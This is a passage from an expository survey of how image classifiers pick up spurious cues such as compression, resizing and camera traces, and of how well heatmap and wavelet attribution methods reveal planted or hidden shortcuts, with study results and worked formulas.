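When each picture was reduced to a single flat colour, leaving nothing to recognise, the model still chose the right collection nearly half the time (bottom rows). This was mainly because YFCC pictures are darker. The other two collections have similar average colours, and the model often confused them. Cutting the pictures into squares 16 pixels wide and shuffling them barely lowered its accuracy, so the model hardly needs the overall arrangement of the scene either.

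The accuracy in each row shows how well a model can do with one kind of information alone, not how much the original network used it. The kinds of information overlap heavily, since an outline also shows up in the high frequencies and a beach affects both the caption and the average colour.

Zeng and colleagues see differences in content and object shape as major causes, partly because accuracy dropped only to 77.4% after they passed the pictures through a network that compresses and reconstructs them. That process should remove many low-level traces. Grad-CAM heatmaps for the network trained on the original pictures also highlighted a herd of elephants, a table and chair, and a pen. They took this as a sign that the network may use objects to identify the collection. That is plausible, but as with the woodpecker's head, the heatmap doesn't show which property of the highlighted area mattered.

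Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that the main cause is the original size of the pictures. The three collections have different typical sizes, but the network needs every input to be 224 by 224 pixels. Software therefore shrinks some pictures a lot and enlarges others, and each kind of resizing leaves a characteristic pattern of sharpness or smoothness.

To test this, they trained three networks to tell the collections apart and then gave them computer-generated textures that show no objects. When the textures measured 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 of 1,000 to DataComp. When the textures measured 640 by 640, a size common in CC, the networks assigned between 493 and 571 of 1,000 to CC. Random guessing would assign about 333 to each collection. The networks were clearly responding to size, though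 less reliably for the larger textures.

In another test, they enlarged DataComp pictures with a network that adds plausible fine detail, then trained a model to tell the enlarged pictures from the originals. Although both sets showed the same things, the model was right 95.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

A third experiment by Saleknia and Sabokrou is harder to interpret. They shrank each picture to 224 by 224 pixels, enlarged it again, and kept only the difference between the result and the original. Networks trained on these differences did slightly better (88% to 89%) than networks trained on the full pictures (84% to 87%). The differences still contain some content, because they consist of the fine detail that shrinking destroys, including the edges of objects, but Saleknia and Sabokrou treat them as pure traces of resizing.

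To measure content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou took features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels to give similar outputs for differently cropped and recoloured versions of a picture. They grouped the pictures into three clusters by these features, without using the collection names. The clusters matched the collections for 47.0% of pictures. On a standard benchmark with ten object types, the same procedure matched the types for 81.8% of pictures. They conclude that the collections differ much less in content than earlier work suggested.

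Clustering could easily miss real differences in content, though, because it finds the most prominent groupings, perhaps people versus landscapes, and these need not follow the boundaries between collections. In the work of Zeng and colleagues, captions identified the collection 63.8% of the time. Image size can't easily explain that result, because a sentence has no pixels and so carries hardly any trace of resizing. The collections seem to differ in both content and size, and either difference is enough for accuracy well above chance. Accuracy on ordinary pictures cannot show how much a network relies on each.

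### Traces of compression and cameras

These networks were trained with labels that rewarded finding any difference between collections. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, asked whether networks trained for other purposes also pick up such traces. They examined 47 pretrained encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers that other software uses for recognition or search. They kept the encoders fixed and trained only a linear classifier on those numbers to predict which processing they had applied to each picture.

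The strongest encoders were those trained to match pictures with captions, such as CLIP. Using the output of some of these, the classifier could distinguish six levels of JPEG compression with over 80% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail, a loss most people don't notice at high quality settings. The classifier also exceeded 80% accuracy in distinguishing three degrees of sharpening and three degrees of resizing.

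Ramos and colleagues then tested for traces of the camera, using 356,459 Flickr photographs with recorded camera data. Owners of different cameras may photograph different things, so the researchers blanked out the central 95% of each picture, which left the encoders unable to recognise objects. They also made sure that no photographer's pictures appeared in both the training and test sets. With only a thin frame left, the classifier identified the right manufacturer out of nine more than 20% of the time for every caption-trained encoder, and over 30% for some, compared with 11% for guessing. The effect is modest, but the frame has almost no content.

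Self-supervised encoders, which learn without labels from heavily altered copies of pictures, generally had the weakest traces of image processing. Ramos and colleagues suspected that the alterations were the reason. They trained a caption-matching model with and without such alterations, and the version trained with them had weaker traces.

### Reading a signature and relying on it

These results establish that models can read a signature. Whether a classifier trained for another task relies on it is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on the training data. Suppose two hospitals contribute equal numbers of X-rays, and 80% of the first hospital's patients have pneumonia but only 20% of the second's. A model that identifies the hospital from the 25 weak statistics, with 89% accuracy, could diagnose every patient from the first hospital with pneumonia and nobody from the second.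 Its diagnoses would be right for

$$0.894\times 0.8+0.106\times 0.2\approx 0.74$$

or 74% of patients, without using the lungs at all. If half the patients in each hospital had pneumonia, the hospital would be just as easy to identify, but the same rule would be right only 50% of the time. Even in the first case, a classifier might learn to use the lungs instead. The same caution applies to the finding, covered in a later section, that networks can recognise a patient's race from X-rays.

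To test whether a model relies on the signature, researchers change it and check whether the answers on the original task change. Ramos and colleagues ran this test on a simple classifier that labels a picture by a vote among the most similar training pictures. When they compressed all the training pictures at one level and the test picture at another, accuracy was typically only slightly lower than when all the pictures had the same compression. Accuracy changed considerably for some encoders when the test picture shared its compression with the training pictures of the wrong classes but not with those of the right class. They describe this second set-up as extreme, but together the results show that even a clearly readable trace may do little harm until it is linked to the label.

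The type of camera can have a similar effect on image search. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a modern smartphone and an older digital camera, then used one photograph to search for its partner. An encoder that had not been trained to distinguish cameras could go from finding the partner almost every time to finding it less than 85% of the time when the other pictures in the pool came from the same type of camera as the query.

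*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) examines GenImage, a benchmark for detecting AI-generated images in which compression was already linked to the label. The benchmark combines real photographs from ImageNet, stored as JPEG files mostly at quality 96 out of 100, with pictures from eight generators, stored as PNG files, a format that loses no detail. A detector can therefore score well by checking for JPEG compression.

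Compressing the generated pictures made standard detectors classify many of them as real. Compression might have done this by destroying signs of generation, so Grommelt and colleagues also compressed real photographs of faces that had never lost detail to JPEG. A detector trained on pictures from the generator Midjourney classified 80.5% of these photographs as real before compression, 94.8% after compression at quality 95 and 100% at quality 60. Real photographs contain no signs of generation, so the detector must have been using compression as evidence that a picture is real.

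Image size was a second shortcut. The generator BigGAN makes 128-by-128-pixel pictures, and a detector trained on them was accurate on most real photographs but not on very small ones, with a side of 100 to 150 pixels.

The researchers then trained new detectors on real and generated pictures with similar sizes and the same compression. This was practical only for the three generators that produce pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, and it left less than a quarter of the training data. Average accuracy across all eight generators still rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for one type of network and from 74.1% to 85.8% for another. Accuracy fell by about 7 points when they trained on Stable Diffusion and tested on Wukong, a generator whose pictures have the same size, probably because the size cue had raised the earlier score.

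The compression problem affects other benchmarks too, so *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) includes separate results for collections in which the real pictures are also uncompressed. The problem can distort tests even of detectors that don't learn from the benchmark. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) describes a detector that seemed to improve when the pictures were heavily compressed. Its score, the chance of ranking a random generated picture above a random real one, rose by 0.022. When the researchers first saved all the pictures at the same quality, the score rose by only 0.011, almost all of it due to BigGAN's pictures. The ranking of the detectors stayed the same, so in this case the compression problem mainly affected the conclusions about robustness.

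Matching compression and size removes only the differences that people have identified. Grommelt and colleagues point out that Stable Diffusion was trained on a different photograph collection from the one GenImage uses for its real pictures, so a detector might still learn to distinguish the two collections by style.

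## Do heatmaps find non-spatial signals that were planted on purpose?

With ordinary photographs, nobody knows for certain which cues a classifier relies on, so nobody can check whether its heatmaps show them. Researchers therefore plant an artificial cue in the training pictures of one class, train a model, and check whether its heatmaps show the cue.

Heatmaps are good at finding a planted cue when it is a small mark in a fixed place. In a textbook demonstration in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a model learned to associate a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner with "automobile". It scored 98.0% on test pictures with the mark and 63.0% on clean ones, while a model trained without the mark scored 86.5% on the clean ones. On marked pictures, the highest point of a basic saliency map fell inside the square 96% of the time, and Grad-CAM's always did. *H-Sets* (2026)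 reports that a newer attribution method also highlighted a decoy patch next to handwritten digits.

These marks are as easy to locate and recognise as the copyright tag on the horse photographs. Two larger experiments also planted blur, and one of them added changes in brightness and colour.

### Forcing the model to use the signal

Adding a cue to the training pictures does not guarantee that the model will use it. In a 2020 experiment, researchers gave dog and bird pictures different backgrounds and assumed that a correct heatmap would highlight only the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a model on the same data and found that it could be accurate with the background alone, with the animal alone, or with both. A heatmap that highlighted the animal might therefore have been correct.

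Their solution is to make every other cue useless by reassigning the labels. In a task with two classes, each picture keeps its true label with probability $r$ and receives the other label otherwise. A model that recognises the two kinds of bird perfectly but ignores the planted signal can then expect an accuracy of at most

$$p^*=\max(r,\,1-r)$$

At $r=0.8$, a model that uses only the original photographs can reach at most 80% accuracy. At $r=0.5$, the labels are random, so nothing in the original photographs predicts them. The researchers then edit the pictures according to the new labels, for instance by blurring all those now labelled "positive". Any model that does clearly better than 50% must be using the edit, since the probability of guessing at least 190 of 200 random labels correctly is about $10^{-44}$.

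Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 Flickr photographs of each of several bird species and trained ResNet-34 networks (a standard convolutional design) from scratch to separate pairs of similar species, such as two kinds of tern. They edited the photographs in five ways, each meant to imitate something that can happen by accident during data collection.

| Edit | What it changes | How it could happen by accident |
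|---|---|---|
| Blur | Everything outside a central circle | Camera motion, or an effect that draws attention to the subject |
| Brightness | Darkens a central disc, most strongly in the middle | Time of day, artificial light |
| Hue | Shifts the colours in a vertical stripe | Faulty conversion between colour formats |
| Noise | Replaces random pixels in a vertical stripe with random colours | Lossy compression, transmission errors |
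| Watermark | Adds "IMG" and four digits at a random place in a rectangle | Labelling by the picture's owner |

The researchers know which pixels each edit can change, so they know which area a heatmap should highlight. They call this area the effective region. If different classes receive different edits, the researchers have to combine the regions. Suppose one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom. A model could identify the second class by the lack of a watermark at the top, so a heatmap that highlights the empty top edge would be right.

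The score for a heatmap is the share of its total importance that falls inside the region. If $s_i$ is the heatmap value of pixel $i$, $D$ the number of pixels and $F$ the region, then

$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D}|s_i|}$$

If a model relies only on the edit, this share should be close to 100%, however large the region. A heatmap of random values would score about 40% for a region that covers 40% of the picture.

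### How much importance fell on the edit?

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 models with $r=0.5$, and 70% of them reached test accuracy above 95%. They computed heatmaps for those models with five methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of 50 noisy copies of the picture), Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered an average of 40% of the picture, but no method came consistently close to 100%.

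On average, a pixel inside the region received about 3.3 times as much importance as a pixel outside it, which is better than random. But almost a third of the importance went to parts of the picture that could not predict the label, and the results varied widely between edits. Zhou and colleagues concluded that even SHAP is hard to trust on real data, where nobody knows which kind of cue to expect.

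The methods were often better at finding a watermark than at finding its absence, although the model's answer on unmarked pictures depended just as much on the missing watermark. LIME, for example, can hide a watermark by greying out a patch, but it cannot add one to a picture that has none. In the textbook demonstration, the basic saliency map peaked in the corner on only 56% of clean pictures, although Grad-CAM still did so on 92%.

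Three further tests checked whether the maps respond to how much the model depends on the edit:

- As training progresses and accuracy rises, the model must rely on the edit more, so the share of importance on the region should rise too. It did so most consistently for SHAP with watermarks. With other methods and edits, the trend was weak or noisy.
- A method should find a faint edit as easily as an obvious one if the model uses both. Zhou and colleagues varied the strength of each edit in five steps, for example from a blur of 2 pixels to one of 10. SHAP found larger watermarks more easily than small ones, and no other combination showed a consistent trend. This is inconvenient, because developers need help mostly with the artefacts that they can't see for themselves.
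- When $r$ is above 0.5, the bird itself becomes informative again, so the importance of the edit may fall.

In the third test, the Shapley value sets a lower limit on the edited region's share of the importance. The limit comes from treating the edited region and the rest of the picture as two players, with accuracy as the payoff. At $r=0.7$, a perfect model's accuracy is 50% with neither player, 100% with the edited region alone or with both, and at most 70% with the rest alone. Revealing the region first adds 50 points and revealing it second adds at least 30, so its average contribution is at least 40 of the 50 points gained, or 80%. In general, the region should receive at least $1.5-r$ of the importance. Across 120 models, SHAP's share for watermarks fell clearly as $r$ rose, and the gradient's share stayed within the permitted range on pictures with a watermark. The other edits showed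 no such pattern, even with SHAP, which is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

Expecting 100% may be slightly too strict for some edits. A dark centre can mean that the picture was edited or just that the bird is dark. A model could compare the centre with its surroundings to decide, and then the pixels outside the region would affect its answer. This might explain some of the missing importance for brightness, but it is a poor explanation for noise, because a stripe of randomly coloured dots is recognisable without any comparison.

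Even a perfect heatmap would show where the edit is but not what it is. If the edit were a blur, the map would highlight a ring around the bird, and most people would probably conclude that the classifier relies on the background. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) suggests that heatmaps failed to help people in one of its practical tests because they lack this information.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers first train a model that is guaranteed to use a known signal, and check that their chosen method highlights it, before examining a real model. This is sensible, but it only covers signals the developers have thought of.

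### Signals that the developer does not know about

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, focus on signals that developers have not thought of. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays without being told that it relies on a hospital tag.

They used three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising ten dog breeds. In each task they planted one of three signals in the training pictures of a single class: a text tag with a hospital's initials, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. For example, in the hand X-rays the tag appeared only on pictures from the "pre-puberty" class. They trained a small convolutional network and a larger ResNet-50, with five models for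 each condition.

Instead of randomising the labels, they tested each finished model directly. They took pictures without the signal that the model did not assign to the planted class, added the signal, and counted how many changed to that class. For a model $f$ and a planted class $j$, this spurious score is

$$\mathrm{SC}=P\big[\,f(x\text{ with signal})=j\;\big|\;f(x)\neq j\,\big]$$

If the tag changed the model's prediction to "pre-puberty" on 180 out of 200 such hand X-rays, the score would be 0.9. Models scoring above 0.85 counted as spurious, and models scoring below 0.1 for every signal and class counted as normal.

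The researchers then compared heatmaps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for two identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. They defined three reliability measures:

- The known spurious signal detection measure compares the spurious model's heatmap for a picture with the signal to an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
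- The cause-for-concern measure compares the heatmaps of the spurious and the normal model for pictures without the signal. A high value is bad, because someone looking at such pictures would see nothing unusual.
- The false alarm measure compares the heatmaps of the two models for pictures with the signal. A high value is bad, because the normal model then appears to use the signal too. A variant compares the normal model's heatmap with the ideal map.

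The table shows how closely the heatmaps from four methods matched the ideal map. The methods are the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, which is a version of the gradient that drops negative values on the way back through the network.

| Pictures and signal | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, tag, model uses it | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
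| Hand, tag, model ignores it | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Hand, blur, model uses it | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Knee, tag, model uses it | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee, tag, model ignores it | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Knee, blur, model uses it | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Dogs, tag, model uses it | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, tag, model ignores it | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
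| Dogs, blur, model uses it | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The methods found the tag moderately well and the blur poorly. More worryingly, on the dog pictures, the gradient map matched the ideal map slightly better when the model ignored the tag (0.76) than when it relied on it (0.71). Many heatmaps highlight sharp, high-contrast edges like the tag's whether or not the model uses them. Guided backpropagation scored highest in every row, both for models that use the tag and for models that ignore it.

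For blur on the hand X-rays, the appendix gives values of 0.70, 0.84, 0.49 and 0.92 for the four methods, which conflict with the 0.13 to 0.21 in the table above. The paper does not define the label on these figures, but in the tag results, the values with this label are close to those for models that use the tag, so it probably refers to the same comparison as the table. Adebayo and colleagues base their conclusions on the low values. These agree in direction with Zhou and colleagues' results, but the exact size of the failure with blur is uncertain.

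The cause-for-concern results are also less clear than the paper suggests. For the tag, the spurious and normal models' heatmaps for clean pictures had a similarity of 0.64 to 0.75 when made with guided backpropagation, but only 0.32 to 0.42 with the other three methods. On the paper's own scale, the second range is weak similarity, so those maps did differ. This would be of little use to the engineer, though, because she has no normal model to compare hers with. Even if she did, two models trained from different random starting points could have different heatmaps without any planted signal.

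Adebayo and colleagues also tested two explanation methods that don't produce heatmaps. One was TCAV, which the 2017 paper *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* introduced. The user collects example pictures of a concept, such as pictures with a tag, and TCAV measures how strongly the model's score for a class responds to that concept inside the network. When the researchers tested for the planted signals directly, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but had trouble detecting the blur. When they tested only legitimate concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the scores did not show that anything was wrong.

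An automatic version of this method uses segments of the pictures as concepts, so users don't have to propose any. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples, and its segmentation did not work for the stripes or the blur. The other method ranked training pictures by their influence on a prediction. For a picture with the signal, it brought up more training pictures with the signal, but the user would have to pick such a picture and then notice what the results had in common.

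### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then gave explanations of the dog-breed models to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They warned only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training pictures or, in the control condition, only the model's predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

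| Explanation | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Spurious model, uninformed | Spurious model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, none of the explanations led people to reject the spurious model, though heatmaps lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Among participants who were told what kind of problem to look for, only those who saw TCAV scores rejected the model, with a median of 2. The informed heatmap group stayed at 3. Medians on a five-point scale can hide smaller differences, and about a quarter of the participants had no familiarity with machine learning. Still, the study is a more realistic test than the border experiment by Achtibat and colleagues, whose participants knew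 exactly which feature to judge.

### A cue that fills the whole picture

Both experiments include non-spatial cues, but each cue covers only part of the image. Zhou and colleagues shift the hue in a stripe, and Adebayo and colleagues blur only the background. The cues need a known location because both groups score a heatmap by comparing it with that location.

Neither score works for a cue that covers the whole image, such as a colour cast. If the region is the entire image, every heatmap, even a random one, has 100% of its importance inside it, as Zhou and colleagues note. With the similarity index, the ideal heatmap would have the same value at every pixel, so a heatmap could match it perfectly and the viewer would learn nothing from it. The experiments therefore leave out cases like the owls photographed at dusk. Heatmaps would probably do no better there than with bounded blur, but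 these results cannot confirm it.

The spurious score needs no region, because it only measures whether adding the signal changes the prediction. The researchers used it to establish that their models relied on the blur, and the heatmaps then largely failed to show this reliance. However, using the score requires knowing which signal to add.

Several newer tests also plant bounded marks, including some that use vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into small squares and learn how strongly each square should influence the others. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) computes heatmaps over the training pictures for two convolutional networks and a vision transformer, showing which training pixels influenced a prediction. The paper ties a patch to the class "dog" and then adds the patch to test pictures of ships. As the model learns the shortcut, it misclassifies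 more of these ships as dogs, and the map should highlight the patch in the training pictures responsible. Unlike Grad-CAM, such a map can reveal a cue that is missing from the picture being examined. A viewer still has to recognise the cue in the training pictures, which is easier with a patch than with a slight tint.

*Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) compares a vision transformer with two older architectures on four image datasets with planted shortcuts. It measures reliance on a shortcut as the difference in accuracy between test images with and without it. Like the spurious score, this measure would work for a global cue.

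### Pooling heatmaps over many pictures

One reply to these results is that people have been looking at heatmaps one at a time. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that audits with explanation methods have repeatedly uncovered hidden failures in accurate models. Some of these audits did so by comparing many heatmaps. For example, people noticed the blue bands at the edges of the aeroplane photographs only after a clustering program had grouped the heatmaps.

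Clustering by position has a weakness. If a watermark appears in a different corner each time, the program will probably sort the pictures into several clusters and not show that they share a cue. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, group by meaning instead. A segmentation model, which outlines named objects and parts, finds the "eyes", "mane" or "hooves" in each picture. For a segment with the mask $M_i$ (1 inside the segment and 0 outside) and a heatmap $A$, the method computes the average importance per pixel:

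$$\bar a_i=\frac{\sum_{x,y}(M_i)_{x,y}\,A_{x,y}}{\sum_{x,y}(M_i)_{x,y}}$$

Averaging or ranking these values over all the pictures produces a Segment Attribution Table, which lists the parts that matter most to the model.

To test the method, Hinns and Martens trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras and put a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra pictures. They varied the share of watermarked zebras and computed the tables on test pictures that all had a watermark. The watermark stood out clearly once about 15% of the zebra training pictures had it. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about 25%, so an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed the problem later. Beyond that point, the gap in accuracy between watermarked and clean test pictures grew from 3.6 to 50 points. At 50 points, the network classified every watermarked picture as a zebra and every other picture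 as a horse.

This is good evidence that pooling reveals cues that are rare or change position. However, the segmentation model outlined only twelve parts that the researchers had listed beforehand, and they replaced "neck" with "watermark" for this experiment, so the list already included the planted cue. A colour cast or grain could not be on such a list, because it isn't a part that a segmentation model can outline.

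### Comparing rankings across three models

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, a method that tests whether a classifier uses the same parts of an image as a model that predicts an attribute that might be linked to the label, such as a patient's sex. Users do not need to describe what the cue looks like.

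OSCAR compares the test model, which is the one being examined, with two others. The baseline model learns the same task from data in which the attribute is balanced across the labels, which makes the shortcut less useful. The attribute model learns to predict the attribute from the same balanced data. OSCAR computes a heatmap for each model and test picture, divides it into regions, and ranks the regions by average importance. Each model's rank profile is the median rank of each region over all the pictures. If the test model uses the shortcut, its profile should resemble the attribute model's in ways that the baseline model's does not.

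An invented example with six regions of a portrait shows why the baseline is necessary. The task is to recognise blond hair, and the attribute is gender.

| Region | Baseline model | Attribute model | Test model A | Test model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Forehead | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Eyes | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Jaw | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Shoulder | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Wall | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

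Model A clearly uses the hair. Its ranks still have a correlation of 0.37 with the attribute model's, because all the models put the shoulder and the wall last. A partial correlation subtracts what the baseline model explains. Write T for the test model, S for the attribute model and B for the baseline model:

$$\rho_{TS\cdot B}=\frac{\rho_{TS}-\rho_{TB}\,\rho_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{TB}^2)(1-\rho_{SB}^2)}}$$

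For model A, the partial correlation is −0.11, so the apparent resemblance disappears. For model B, which relies on the jaw, the ordinary correlation is 0.94 and the partial correlation is still 0.93.

Achara and colleagues trained models on three kinds of images. For portraits, the test model's training data contained 4,975 blond women and 4,975 men who were not blond, but only 25 blond men and 25 women who were not blond. They created similar imbalances between sex and fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and between sex and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The partial correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for portraits, 0.76 to 0.92 for chest X-rays, and 0.89 for brain scans. They fell as the training data became more balanced, as a measure of shortcut reliance should. The pattern was similar with a vision transformer and a different attribution method.

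A common alternative is to test whether a simple classifier can predict the attribute from the network's internal features. The classifier did almost equally well on the biased and the balanced models. On the chest X-rays, where the attribute was sex, it scored 0.924 for the most biased ResNet-50 and 0.909 for the balanced one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), even though the biased network was far less accurate for some groups of patients.

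Achara and colleagues claim that OSCAR can distinguish localised cues from diffuse ones, which are spread over much of the picture. As the training data became more balanced, the partial correlation for portraits dropped below zero, so the test model came to favour different regions from the attribute model. For chest X-rays, the correlation mostly fell towards zero. Achara and colleagues suggest that signs of gender in a portrait occupy particular parts of the face, so a model can avoid them, whereas signs of sex in a chest X-ray may include shadows from breast tissue across much of the picture.

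They acknowledge that this is not certain. Fluid around the lungs also appears in different places in different patients, so the baseline model may have no stable profile to compare with. The result also depended on the network. With InceptionV3, another convolutional design, the partial correlation for chest X-rays ended slightly below zero, and the maps suggested more localised cues. The researchers planted the link between sex and the label, but not the visible signs of sex, so they have no ground truth for where these signs are or how far they spread. A planted colour cast or change in brightness would have tested the claim more directly.

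To try to repair the models, Achara and colleagues reduced the weight of the regions that OSCAR linked to the shortcut and increased the weight of those linked to the task. For portraits, the ResNet-50's accuracy on its worst group rose from 21% to 75%, while randomly displaced weights left it at about 21% on average. For chest X-rays, the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy rose only from 26% to 30%, and InceptionV3's fell from 35% to 33%. This is some indirect evidence that the cue in the X-rays has no region whose weight could be reduced, though the varying position of the fluid could also explain it.

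A truly global cue could also produce misleading results. The mean-brightness model has the same gradient at every pixel, so all its regions would tie in a gradient map and there would be no ranking to compare. With Integrated Gradients and a black baseline, a test model and an attribute model that both used brightness would rank the regions by how bright they usually are. The high correlation would correctly indicate a shortcut, but the map of responsible regions would highlight the brightest parts of the picture.

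OSCAR also requires the pictures to be roughly aligned, so that a given region shows the same part of the face or body each time. Someone must also suspect that the classifier relies on a particular attribute, and the training pictures must be labelled with that attribute. A hospital that never recorded which scanner took each X-ray could not train the attribute model needed to test for a scanner shortcut.

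## What changes if importance is assigned to frequencies instead of pixels?

The methods covered so far assign importance to pixels or regions. The same arithmetic can instead divide the classifier's score among patterns that add up to the picture, such as the waves of the Fourier transform. If the classifier relies on grain, most of the importance should go to the fine patterns, wherever the grain is in the picture.

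### The same gradient in different units

Suppose a reversible transform $W$ turns the pixel values $x$ into a list of coefficients $z$, each of which gives the amount of one pattern in the picture. The inverse transform rebuilds the picture, so $x=W^{-1}z$. The classifier still receives pixels, but changing a coefficient changes some of the pixels and therefore the score. The chain rule adds up these effects:

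$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial z_k}=\sum_i\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial z_k}$$

The first factor is the ordinary pixel gradient. The second depends only on the transform.

Two common transforms are the Fourier transform and the wavelet transform. Fourier waves run across the whole picture, so their coefficients show which frequencies matter but not where. Wavelets are short waves that each cover only a small patch. They come in several sizes, called scales, each twice as large as the one before, so a wavelet coefficient shows how much detail of a certain size there is and roughly where.

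Take a row of four pixels and a model with the score

$$S=\frac{x_1-x_2+x_3-x_4}{4}$$

which is high when bright and dark pixels alternate. Its gradient is 0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25, so a heatmap of absolute values gives every pixel the same importance. A model that uses mean brightness has exactly the same heatmap. The simplest wavelet, named after the mathematician Alfréd Haar, describes the row with four other numbers:

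$$a=\frac{x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4}{2},\quad b=\frac{x_1+x_2-x_3-x_4}{2},\quad d_1=\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2},\quad d_2=\frac{x_3-x_4}{\sqrt2}$$

Here $a$ measures overall brightness, $b$ compares the left half with the right half, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ compare neighbouring pixels within each half. The alternation score equals $\frac{\sqrt2}{4}(d_1+d_2)$ and the brightness score equals $a/2$.

| Size of the gradient | Alternation model | Brightness model |
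|---|---|---|
| Each of the four pixels | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $a$, overall brightness | 0 | 0.5 |
| $b$, left half against right half | 0 | 0 |
| $d_1$, fine detail on the left | 0.35 | 0 |
| $d_2$, fine detail on the right | 0.35 | 0 |

The wavelet gradients separate the two models, which the heatmap could not do because it had discarded the signs of the pixel gradient. The wavelet transform adds no information, since it only rearranges the signed pixel gradient.

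The Fourier transform concentrates the weight even more, on a single coefficient, because alternation is one wave that completes two cycles across the row. But if the model used only the left pair of pixels, the Haar gradient would fall on $d_1$ alone, while the Fourier gradient would spread over the one-cycle and two-cycle waves.

Assigning importance to Haar coefficients also fixes the earlier example in which a brightness model seemed to recognise a bright object. Integrated Gradients on pixels credited the object when the baseline was black and the background when it was white. When applied to the Haar coefficients, it gives all the credit to $a$, which gets 0.5 with a black baseline, 0 with mid-grey and −0.5 with white. The amount still depends on the baseline, but the black and white baselines both show that the model uses brightness, while mid-grey gives no evidence.

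Missing detail is still harder to attribute. The earlier "blur" model gave a uniform grey row its highest score, 1, and Integrated Gradients showed nothing. Switching to wavelets does not help if all the baseline's coefficients are zero, because the fine coefficients of a uniform row are also zero and so do not change along the path. The baseline has to contain the detail that the picture lacks. With a baseline row of 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, the score is 0.88, and the fine coefficients $d_1$ and $d_2$ each receive 0.06 of the 0.12 difference. The pixels receive 0.02, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.02, which wrongly makes the middle of the row look more important.

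### Wavelet gradients in real networks

Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024) apply the chain rule to real classifiers in *One Wave To Explain Them All*. Their Wavelet Attribution Method computes a picture's wavelet coefficients, rebuilds the picture from them, passes it through the network, and computes the gradient with respect to the coefficients in one backward pass. One version averages the gradients of several noisy copies, like SmoothGrad, and another integrates them from a baseline, like Integrated Gradients. An earlier method in *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution* (2023) masked the coefficients instead and needed many altered copies of each picture.

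Each scale of an image has separate coefficients for horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. Because a scale means the same thing in every image, researchers can add up the importance at each scale and average it over a collection. Unlike region-based comparisons such as OSCAR, this does not require the images to be roughly aligned.

Kasmi and colleagues tested whether the top-ranked wavelet coefficients matter to the classification, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures and four networks. The deletion score is the average class probability as the software removes features, starting with the top-ranked, so lower is better. The insertion score is the average as the software adds features to an empty input in the same order, so higher is better. Faithfulness is the insertion score minus the deletion score. The two versions of the wavelet method had average faithfulness of 0.386 and 0.373, compared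 with 0.107 for Grad-CAM and 0.001 for Integrated Gradients on pixels.

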